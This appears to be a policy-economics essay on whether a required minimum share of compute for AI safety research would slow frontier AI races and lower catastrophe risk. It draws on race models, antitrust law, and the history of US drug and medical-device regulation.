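Suppose a leader has 100 units of research compute and a follower has 60. Neither does any safety research, and both double their compute every six months. The follower needs about 0.74 of a doubling to match what the leader has today, so it is 4.4 months behind. The table shows what happens if one or both must move 20% of their research compute from capabilities to safety.

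| Who must meet the 20% floor | Leader's capability compute | Follower's capability compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 60 | 4.4 months |
| Both | 80 | 48 | 4.4 months |
| Leader only | 80 | 60 | 2.5 months |
| Follower only | 100 | 48 | 6.4 months |

Under a common floor, each developer reaches any given level of capability compute 1.9 months later, but the gap between them stays the same because the ratio of their capability compute doesn't change. A leader that met the floor alone would lose 1.9 months of its lead. If it alone gave 40% to safety, it would lose its entire lead, whereas a common floor of 40% would delay both developers by 4.4 months without changing the gap.

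Other precautions create the same problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

A common floor preserves the gap only if both developers take the safety compute from the same use. A leader with many customers could take it from the compute that serves them and keep 100 units for capability research. If the follower had no customers, its capability research would fall to 48 units and the gap would grow to 6.4 months, as if the floor covered only the follower.

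### Equal floors and unequal burdens

Developers also start from different safety shares. Under a floor of 20% of research compute, a developer already at 15% cuts capability research from 85% to 80% of its compute, a reduction of 5.9%. A developer at 2% cuts it from 98% to 80%, a reduction of 18.4%. If compute doubles every six months, these cuts cause delays of about 0.5 and 1.8 months, so the developer that already spent more on safety gains about 1.2 months on the other.

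That gain makes up for what the careful developer lost by acting alone. If the leader with 100 units gives 15% to safety and the follower with 60 units gives 2%, they have 85 and 58.8 units left for capability research, and the leader is 3.2 months ahead. A 20% floor for both restores the lead to 4.4 months.

A floor can even change which developer leads. A developer with 100 units of research compute that gives 30% to safety has 70 units left for capabilities. It trails a rival that has 80 units and gives only 2% to safety, which leaves 78.4. A 20% floor doesn't affect the first developer, which already exceeds it, but cuts the rival's capabilities compute to 64 units.

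Developers that already do a lot of safety research therefore have a commercial reason to support a floor and to care about its level. The developer at 15% gains 1.2 months on the developer at 2% from a 15% floor. It gains the same from a 20% floor, because both developers end up with equal shares in either case. The 15% floor is better for the developer at 15% because it doesn't require that developer to raise its share.

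### Agreeing on safety effort and agreeing on speed

Coordination on pace is implicit if the parties agree only on safety effort and slow down because of the compute they give up. It is explicit if they agree on the pace itself, for example by setting a date before which nobody may release a more capable model, or by limiting the compute each may use for training.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) comes close to the implicit kind. It argues that labs could avoid a race to the bottom by working together on safety research.

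An explicit agreement to wait two months delays the next model by two months if everyone keeps to it. A floor may not delay it at all, because developers can comply fully without slowing down if they take the compute from serving customers, buy more of it, or choose safety projects that also advance capabilities. But developers can agree on a floor even if they disagree about how fast is too fast, and they don't have to tell one another when they plan to train or release a model. They do need trustworthy records of how each company uses its compute.

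An agreement on safety effort that sets no minimum share may have no effect on the pace of AI development. In late September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits each company to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that it is voluntary and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. He concludes that, in his model, it will not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

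### What race models predict

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its set-up. Each firm has a capability, meaning how quickly it could develop the technology without precautions, and chooses how much to slow down for safety. The fastest firm wins, but a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

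A common minimum would counter this. If every firm would otherwise choose less safety than the minimum, and safety slows them all by the same amount, the most capable firm still wins and a disaster becomes less likely. The race also takes longer, even though the firms haven't agreed to slow down.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not the firm took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

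If firms can spend resources only on safety or speed, a binding floor of 20% for safety leaves at most 80% for speed, so the slowdown is automatic. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But in the model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk, since they spend some of the extra on safety. A limit on total compute, another common constraint, could therefore backfire where a minimum safety share would not.

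Gan's model has a third use for compute, serving customers, and this changes the result. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each is more likely to win if it finishes early. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, and accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least:

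**Required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

N is the number of labs, which is 3. The monthly discount rate, r, is how much less a payoff is worth for each month it is delayed, and is 0.25%. κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan sets it to 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, which Gan sets to 0.5. The first term is then 0.75% and the second 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

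A single lab loses only about 2.75% for each month it waits, of which 2.5 points are the lost chance of winning. But in Gan's set-up each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the reduction in hazard has to be three times as large to justify waiting. If all three labs delayed together, their odds of winning would not change and they would count the whole hazard, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

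Gan uses this model to compare one lab's restraint with a common rule. If one lab cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three labs. A lab that makes a smaller cut, to 10%, does only slightly better in relative terms, achieving 30% of the reduction from a common 10% limit.

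Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic about acting alone. They find that if one company credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small amount of restraint, depending on how large the prize is relative to what a lab keeps if it loses. With his baseline numbers, their pace doesn't change.

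The common rule in that comparison limits capability research directly, so it is an explicit agreement on pace. A common safety floor is much less effective in Gan's model, where labs lose nothing by taking compute from customers. In the case described earlier, a 25% safety share at every lab raises capability research to 75% of compute. On his research clock, the endpoint then comes about two months earlier. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs do more safety research.

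If a second rule kept customers' share of compute at 45%, a 25% safety floor would leave at most 30% for capability research, and the endpoint would arrive about three months late. Whether a common floor acts as a coordinated slowdown therefore depends largely on whether developers can take compute from customers.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model safety progress as independent of the firms' choices. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment, while a safety threshold advances at a constant speed g. Developing beyond the threshold exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

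If the risk is constant above the threshold, the outcome depends on where it lies relative to two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps both at the threshold permanently.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace, meaning that they advance together no faster than safety does.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

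A safety floor could slow the firms by making the threshold advance faster. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the risk is 0.4. If safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If a floor raised the speed of safety to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the firms could sustain a pace of 0.75 instead of racing at full speed. They would slow down because safety research made restraint worthwhile, without the floor taking any compute from capabilities.

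But pacing would not be guaranteed, since each firm might still race because it expected the other to. When risk rises steadily with distance from the threshold, firms may in some cases race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop. Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. If firms learn about a rival's model only when it is deployed, the delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough. Frequent audits of compute would help shorten it, whether the agreement was about safety effort or speed.

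### Developers outside the rule

A domestic floor doesn't cover foreign developers. It also can't withdraw released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an uncovered developer keeps to its schedule, the floor can delay the frontier by at most that developer's lag behind the covered leader.

IFP puts the top US labs about 13 months ahead of Chinese labs. This figure is converted from compute, so the gap in what the models can do may be different. The next table includes two smaller gaps as examples. The simple formula gives delays of 1.9 and 4.4 months for floors of 15% and 25% of all compute, and the twelve-month delay is Dean and Larsen's estimate for a strict cap on capability research.

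| Delay at covered developers | Frontier's delay if the outsider is 13 months behind | 3 months behind | 1 month behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.9 months | 1 month |
| 4.4 months | 4.4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 1 month |

If the covered developers lead by 13 months, a moderate floor's full slowdown remains, though their lead shrinks to 11.1 months under a 15% floor and 8.6 months under a 25% floor. If they lead by only one month, they lose first place, and the delay shrinks by nearly half under the 15% floor (from 1.9 months) and by about three quarters under the 25% floor (from 4.4 months).

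Outsiders may not keep to their schedule, however. If they learn from the leaders' publications or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, they slow down when the leaders do, because they have less to copy. Suppose an outsider starts one month behind and loses half a month for every month the leader loses. When the leader loses 1.9 months, the outsider loses 0.95 and is still slightly behind, so the full 1.9-month delay remains even though the lead has almost vanished. Outsiders could also speed up, for instance if researchers and customers left the covered developers for them.

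Open publication could in theory make a floor unnecessary. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would choose together, since none could get ahead. He adds that in practice labs publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

Critics of a domestic floor argue that it slows only the safer side, because it covers developers that answer to a government concerned about safety and misses others that may take fewer precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. RAND modeled international competition and finds that incentives will continue to favor accelerating, which also gives little reason to expect restraint abroad.

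A supporter can reply that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety, and a floor is one way to do that. Giving up about two months of a 13-month lead for a large increase in safety research seems reasonable. It would be a bad trade if the lead were really only a month or two, or if regulators kept raising the floor until the lead was gone.

The reply is stronger if rivals would also prefer to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the US and China. In their middle range of risk, each side would slow down if it expected the other to. The belief that a rival will race regardless can itself cause a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how this belief could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

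### The competition-law objection

US law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a floor. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a "naked" agreement to restrict output, one with no other purpose, as illegal without examining its effects. Courts judge restraints that accompany a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

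Developers that each promise 20% of their research compute to safety have promised to use no more than 80% for capabilities. A court could see this as a joint limit on innovation, especially if the companies' documents described it as a way to slow down. The companies could answer that each still decides how much compute to buy and when to release its models. The law firm Holland & Knight writes that an agreement to slow capabilities together would look very different to a court from one to invest jointly in safety research "while independently determining our development timelines".

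A safety motive may not be a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for agreements to slow AI, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies.

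Officials have been skeptical of an exemption too. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety and invited the labs to bring him specific concerns. A 2014 policy statement from the two agencies offers some reassurance to companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but the Mondaq article cautions that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development.

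Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four subscribers, who allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging the slowdown among themselves.

A floor imposed by law would avoid much of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying a statute instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. One of the Chamber's experts similarly rejected an exemption and called for regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers lack the incentives to keep AI safe on their own.

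## Whether the delay itself lowers risk

A safety floor can lower risk by adding safety research and, if the compute comes from capability research, by giving safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. A floor that takes its compute from customers adds the research without the extra time, so comparing the two sources shows the effect of the delay alone.

### State risk and step risk

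*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. State risk is the danger per month spent at a given level of capability. For example, an AI model might act against its developer's intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it is in use. Step risk, which the paper calls transition risk, is the danger per unit of capability gained, for example from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

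Slower progress adds to state risk because the developer spends more months at each level. It leaves step risk unchanged because the developer still takes the same steps. Suppose the current model carries a risk of 1% a month and developing its successor carries a risk of 3%. The risks add up to 9% if the successor takes six months and 11% if it takes eight.

Delay can still lower total risk if the developer learns enough in the meantime. Suppose later models carry a combined risk of 40%, and each month of safety research removes 8% of the remaining risk. A delay of two months would then remove about 6 percentage points of later risk and add only 2 points of state risk.

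Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this comparison into a formula for a short pause after which development continues as it would have done:

**Hazard saved per month of delay = m × A − w**

Here m is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead (the monthly risks added together), and w is the state risk of waiting another month. A cumulative hazard of H means a 1 − e^(−H) probability of catastrophe, so Gan's 75% probability at full speed corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117.

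Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more favorable to speed. They find that if danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress cannot raise the chance of an eventual catastrophe. Either technology eventually becomes safe, and civilization should get there quickly, or it never does, and catastrophe is certain at any speed. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high.

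Their result assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together, but they also give an example in which it doesn't. In that example, danger is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time, perhaps because safety policies and tools improve regardless of how fast technology grows. Civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if it grows too fast. A safety floor resembles this example more than the general case, since it slows capability research while adding to safety research.

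Step risk may also depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that risky developments could be more dangerous when they happen at the same time than when they happen one after another. In that case, a slowdown would reduce step risk too. That seems plausible for AI if developers who hurry have less time to examine one model before they train the next.

### How much the delay contributes in Gan's model

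Gan measures the effect of time starting from the split in which customers supply all the extra safety compute and safety research gets 14.8% of the total. From there, he moves a little more compute into safety research and compares the two sources. Compute from customers only adds research. Compute from capability research adds the same research, but it also slows progress, which has two opposing effects:

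- The knowledge effect is the hazard that slower progress removes, because safety research has longer to accumulate before each capability arrives.
- The exposure effect is the hazard that slower progress adds, because the developer spends longer at each level.

| Productivity of safety research | Knowledge effect | Exposure effect | Net hazard removed by slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 1.002 | 0.183 | 0.819 |
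| One tenth of that | 0.555 | 0.900 | −0.345 |

These figures are rates of change per unit of compute share, where one unit is all of the developer's compute, so they must be divided by 100 to get the effect of one percentage point. Moving a point from customers to safety research cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.033. Moving it from capability research instead cuts the hazard by about 0.041, or 25% more. The first move lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points and the second by about 1.8. The extra reduction comes from a delay of only about three days.

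Larger changes show the same pattern. The split that takes resources from customers to fund safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The split that takes them from capability research has a nearly identical safety share and a delay of 1.2 months, and it lowers the probability to 54.8%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the safety research, and the delay adds about 3 points.

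The delay stops lowering risk if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes. Less safety knowledge then accumulates during the extra time, and each month at a given capability level is more dangerous because the models are less well protected. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, a floor that takes resources from capability research still lowers risk, but by less than one that takes them from customers, because the delay adds risk that offsets part of the safety research's benefit.

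If nobody learns anything from safety research, moving compute to it from capability research raises risk, because equally dangerous models stay in use for longer. Taking the compute from customers instead would leave the risk unchanged. The increase requires some state risk, because a slower pace never raises risk when there is only step risk.

Safety research that teaches nothing seems unlikely, but nobody has measured its productivity in these terms. Gan chose the value so that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is AI Futures Project's estimate for a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it, and Gan assumes that this system would have the same effect as a 12-month pause. He also assumes that half of the hazard at full speed is state risk. A larger fraction would strengthen the exposure effect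 and weaken the case for delay. The 75% matters less, because scaling all the risks down by the same factor reduces the hazard saved from either source by that factor and leaves the 25% advantage unchanged.

### The overhang objection

A common objection to slowing AI is that it only postpones progress. While a restriction is in force, companies keep installing chips and researchers keep having ideas. This unused potential is called an overhang. When the restriction ends, developers can use it all at once, and capabilities jump.

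*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes this objection to a six-month pause in training. In Gan's research clock, a developer that stops capability research for the first six months and then gives it 50% of compute again would reach the endpoint only about 2.4 months late, because its compute would have doubled in the meantime. It would also pass through the upper half of the capability range in 2.5 months instead of 2.9, so it would have less time at the levels where most of the danger lies.

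A permanent safety share has no end date at which the overhang is released. The developer keeps using its remaining capability compute as its total compute grows, so progress continues and new ideas get tested, though more slowly. The essay similarly argues that slowdowns in general release some of the pressure that a complete halt would build up. Any jump would also be limited, because with a 15% floor taken from capability research, the developer is never more than 1.9 months behind its original schedule if compute doubles every six months.

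The objection still partly applies. Growing compute gradually weakens the floor's effect on speed. Under the same 15% floor, progress at a given level of capability is about 11% slower at the start of Gan's scenario but only about 4% slower at the end. If regulators repealed the floor, the developer could also increase its capability compute by a quarter overnight and speed up by about 12%. That is a much smaller jump than after a six-month halt, when research would resume about 41% faster than before.

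A regulator could prevent the jump after a halt by letting capability research resume with a smaller share of compute. If compute doubled during a six-month halt, 25% of the new total would equal 50% of the old one. If the share stayed at 25%, the developer would repeat its original path exactly six months late. The regulator would have to limit capability research as well as set a safety floor, because the developer could otherwise meet the floor with compute taken from customers instead of from capability research.

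A jump can even reduce state risk, because the developer spends less time at the dangerous levels. Gan notes that an early pause may therefore lower total hazard even if nobody learns anything from it. According to the essay, an overhang that keeps growing poses more serious problems. More actors can exceed the limit as doing so becomes cheaper, and those who obey it have more to gain by breaking it. A constant floor is less prone to these problems than a long pause, since the gap between permitted and possible capabilities stays small.

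### When a month of delay is worth most

In Gan's main scenario, delay is most valuable at the beginning. Early models are not very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk, and whatever researchers learn makes every later model safer. About three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months. By month 15.9, the current model is so dangerous, and the end of the scenario is so close, that another month of delay raises the total hazard. These results assume that the danger ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. If it continued afterward, later delays would be worth more because there would be more hazard left to prevent.

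The essay on slowing AI argues for waiting to slow down until AI nears a "critical window", a range of capabilities just below the dangerous ones. In that window, researchers can study models similar to the ones they worry about and use them to help with the research. A pause long before the window may add no time within it. The essay therefore favors a slowdown that starts before the window and lasts until further preparation achieves little. Researchers need to use the time in the window well, because a longer stay also gives thieves more time to steal a model and others more time to misuse it.

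Gan tests how much this matters by varying how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve and how many of its findings still apply to stronger models. In the test, the developer pauses capability research for 12 months, uses the freed compute for safety research, and then resumes its original path.

| Productivity of safety research at the endpoint | Knowledge that still applies at the endpoint | Best month to start the pause | Fall in probability of catastrophe if it starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
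|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when later research is more productive and earlier knowledge becomes outdated. Even then, choosing the best start date improves the result by only about 3 percentage points. An early start looks reasonable for a regulator who doesn't know where the critical window is, although a much larger rise in productivity could change that.

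A constant floor adds most of its delay early. With a 15% floor taken from capability research, the developer reaches the middle of Gan's capability range 1.15 months late. The floor then adds only 0.12 months, or about four days, to the upper half. The first month of delay is useful if early lessons still apply to later models, but if the important work can only happen near the dangerous capabilities, the floor adds almost no time for it.

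Starting the same floor at the halfway point would add about 0.3 months to the upper half, because the developer would not have gained extra compute from an earlier delay. Adding 1.3 months to the upper half would require a floor of nearly a third of all compute from the halfway point onward. The critical-window argument therefore supports a floor that rises with capabilities, or a separate limit on capability research near the dangerous levels.

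### The benefits that delay postpones

Delay also postpones whatever good the more capable models would do. Gan estimates this loss for a policy that puts all compute into safety research for 7.5 months and then lets development follow its original path. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over five years, counting both the 7.5 months without service and the later arrival of better models.

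Customers lose much less under a moderate floor. With the split that delays the endpoint by 1.2 months, they lose about 0.4% of the value of services over five years. That figure assumes they could never use more than 45% of compute, and the loss would be larger if they could. The same loss equals 11.5% of the value of services during the original 18 months.

Gan's measure values the quantity and quality of AI services. It does not count particular benefits, such as patients whom an earlier medical discovery would have saved, or dangers that AI might reduce. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would probably help humanity survive other risky technologies, such as synthetic biology. Delaying AI would also delay that help. The paper proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which a safety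 floor does only within AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a richer society can spend more on safety, so slower growth may postpone that spending. In their illustrative simulation, jumping ahead by ten years of technological growth raises the probability of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. At that rate, losing a month or two would lower it by about a hundredth of a point. This loss is tiny next to the 3-point gain that Gan attributes to a delay of similar length, but his estimate starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe.

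The benefit of delay is much smaller for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. If the probability at full speed were 5% and his other assumptions held, the added safety research would lower it to about 3.1%, and the 1.2-month delay would lower it by another 0.2 percentage points. Whether that is worth losing 0.4% of five years of AI services depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Many people would accept the trade if the catastrophe were a permanent loss of human control.

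## What drug regulation shows about safety rules and innovation

No government has yet tried a safety floor on AI developers, so the delays estimated so far come from models. Drug regulation has a much longer record. In 1962 the United States made it harder to get new drugs approved. Over the next eight years, companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs a year as before, though economists disagree about how much of that fall the law caused.

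### The 1962 drug amendments

A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, and gave the agency at most 180 days to refuse. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry, where critics alleged that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs and promoted them to doctors with exaggerated claims, and that patients therefore paid high prices for drugs that did little for them.

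Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted on this complaint alone. Then came thalidomide, which caused deformities in the babies of European mothers who had taken it. The FDA had kept the drug off the US market under the existing law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, and Congress worried that companies were exposing people to dangerous drugs during testing. The amendments it passed in 1962 made four main changes:

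- A company had to prove that a drug was effective for its intended use as well as safe.
- The FDA no longer had a deadline for its decision.
- Companies had to submit their plans for human trials, and the FDA could change or stop a trial.
- Advertisements could claim only the effects that a company had established before the FDA.

The amendments' main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster that got them passed. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank critical of the FDA, quotes two drug researchers who believe the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the US market.

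### Peltzman's estimate of the lost drugs

Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect higher sales, and that they judge future sales by recent prescriptions and spending on doctors. In his model, companies close part of the gap each year between the number of drugs they want and the number they have. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict introductions after 1962.

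The model predicted 41 new drugs a year, almost the same as the earlier average, but companies introduced about 25 fewer. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He counted only new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before.

One objection is that the fall began before the law, with introductions dropping from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model explains almost all of that drop by market conditions and predicts a gradual recovery to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s, which did not happen. But the model's good fit to 15 years of data does not guarantee that it predicts the next eight well. His comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

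Fewer new drugs could still have been good for patients if the missing ones didn't work. To find out, Peltzman converted the change into money:

1. He estimated how much buyers valued new drugs above the price they paid, using the drugs' prices and market shares. This surplus fell from $51.9 million to $9.9 million a year for each year's new drugs, a loss of $42 million.
2. A drug benefits patients for many years. At a discount rate of 10%, a perpetual loss of $42 million a year is worth $420 million today, or about 8% of annual drug sales.
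3. He subtracted the money that the law saved on ineffective drugs. If exaggerated claims had fooled buyers before 1962, demand should have dropped once they had tried the drugs. It hardly changed over four years, so the estimated saving was tiny.
4. He added about $50 million a year because new drugs had competed with old ones and held prices down.

After further adjustments, he concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases. This figure is much smaller than the 60% fall in new drugs because most of the drugs people bought were older ones. It measures what consumers lose, unlike the implicit tax rate of a safety floor.

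Buyers may be poor judges of medicine, so Peltzman also checked expert opinion. He used the American Medical Association's evaluations to list every drug that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. The list included 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70, a lower share, though the difference could be due to chance. The money wasted on these drugs was about the same fraction of the benefit from new drugs in both periods. He concluded that the law had reduced waste mainly by reducing the number of new drugs of every kind.

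This calculation leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman covered in separate work. The omission matters for any comparison with AI, because the main purpose of an AI safety floor is to prevent rare disasters.

### How much of the fall the law caused

The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. It later argued that the decline was real but companies had already made the easier discoveries. Other observers thought thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, or that better science had made safety testing more expensive. Peltzman's method can't separate these explanations from the effect of the law, because it attributes to the law everything that his measures of demand don't explain.

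Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison to separate the effect of American regulation from other causes. British companies had the same scientific opportunities as American ones and the same memory of thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table gives research spending per new drug discovered and introduced in each country, calculated from the paper's figures.

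| Period | United States, millions of 1963 dollars | Britain, millions of 1963 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

By 1966–70, the cost of a new drug had risen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American costs would otherwise have risen as much as Britain's, the amendments doubled the cost. More detailed comparisons give estimates of a 1.8- to 2.3-fold increase due to the amendments.

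These estimates may be too low. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States, yet Grabowski and colleagues treat the whole increase in British costs as unrelated to regulation. British costs more than doubled after Britain tightened its rules in 1971, as one would expect if such rules are expensive. However, the study compares only two countries over a short period and may not account for other differences between them.

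The evidence on the other explanations is mixed. Drugs introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of US drug sales, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up 5.5%, so it is unlikely that only unimportant drugs disappeared. The economist Martin Baily had earlier found that both regulation and a shortage of opportunities raised costs. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, Baily's measure of that shortage no longer had a statistically significant effect. But something other than US law must have tripled costs in Britain, and they couldn't determine from their study what it was.

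The disagreement with Peltzman is smaller than it looks. US companies increased their research spending severalfold during the period, which made up for much of the worldwide rise in costs. If the amendments multiplied the cost of developing a drug by 1.8 to 2.3, and companies would have spent the same amount without them, about 29 to 37 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962 instead of 16. On this rough calculation, the amendments account for 13 to 21 of the 25 drugs a year that Peltzman found missing.

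### Staffing and deadlines

Part of the delay caused by an approval rule depends on how the regulator is run. The average FDA review took seven months before the 1962 amendments and 27 months by 1967. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. At that rate, 200 more staff would shorten a review by 6.6 months, almost the length of the average review before 1962.

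Much of the money for extra staff came from drug companies. A 1992 law, which Congress renewed in 1997 and 2002, let the FDA charge fees for reviewing applications. It also set targets for how quickly the agency should act. Critics feared that the fees would give the industry too much influence. Carpenter and colleagues found that the amount of funding affected review times much more than its source did.

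The FDA can meet a deadline for acting on an application by asking for more evidence, without approving the drug. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, therefore treat the effect on final approval times as a separate question. Speed alone is also not a sufficient measure of success. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* also takes into account how long drugs stay on the market before they are withdrawn.

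Management can affect how quickly drugs are approved even when the law stays the same. From 1963 to 1973, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. The Cato Institute's *Rx* gives new managers in the responsible division some of the credit for clearing the backlog afterward.

Lighter regulation can reduce innovation if it mainly helps imitators. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 law that made it easier to bring generic drugs (copies of existing drugs) to market. More manufacturers entered and prices fell. The paper finds that easier entry for generics discourages the invention of new drugs, although consumers gain more from competition than they lose from reduced innovation.

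### Medical devices moved to lighter rules

The drug studies compare whole countries or periods, in which many things changed at once. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) has a better comparison because the FDA eased its rules for some types of medical device and not for others. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average. For a Class II device, a company need only show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, which costs about $24 million and delays sales by ten months. A company making Class I devices generally just registers its facility.

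Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it did not move, before and after the change. For example, the FDA moved soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I. The comparison group included devices with closely matching records of earlier innovation, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA moved later. Innovation in the two groups followed similar trends before the changes.

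| Outcome | After moving from Class III to Class II | After moving from Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140% | Up by 62%, but not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison |
| New companies entering | Up by 600% | Up by 72% |
| Deaths, hospitalizations and life-threatening events | No significant change | Significantly fewer |

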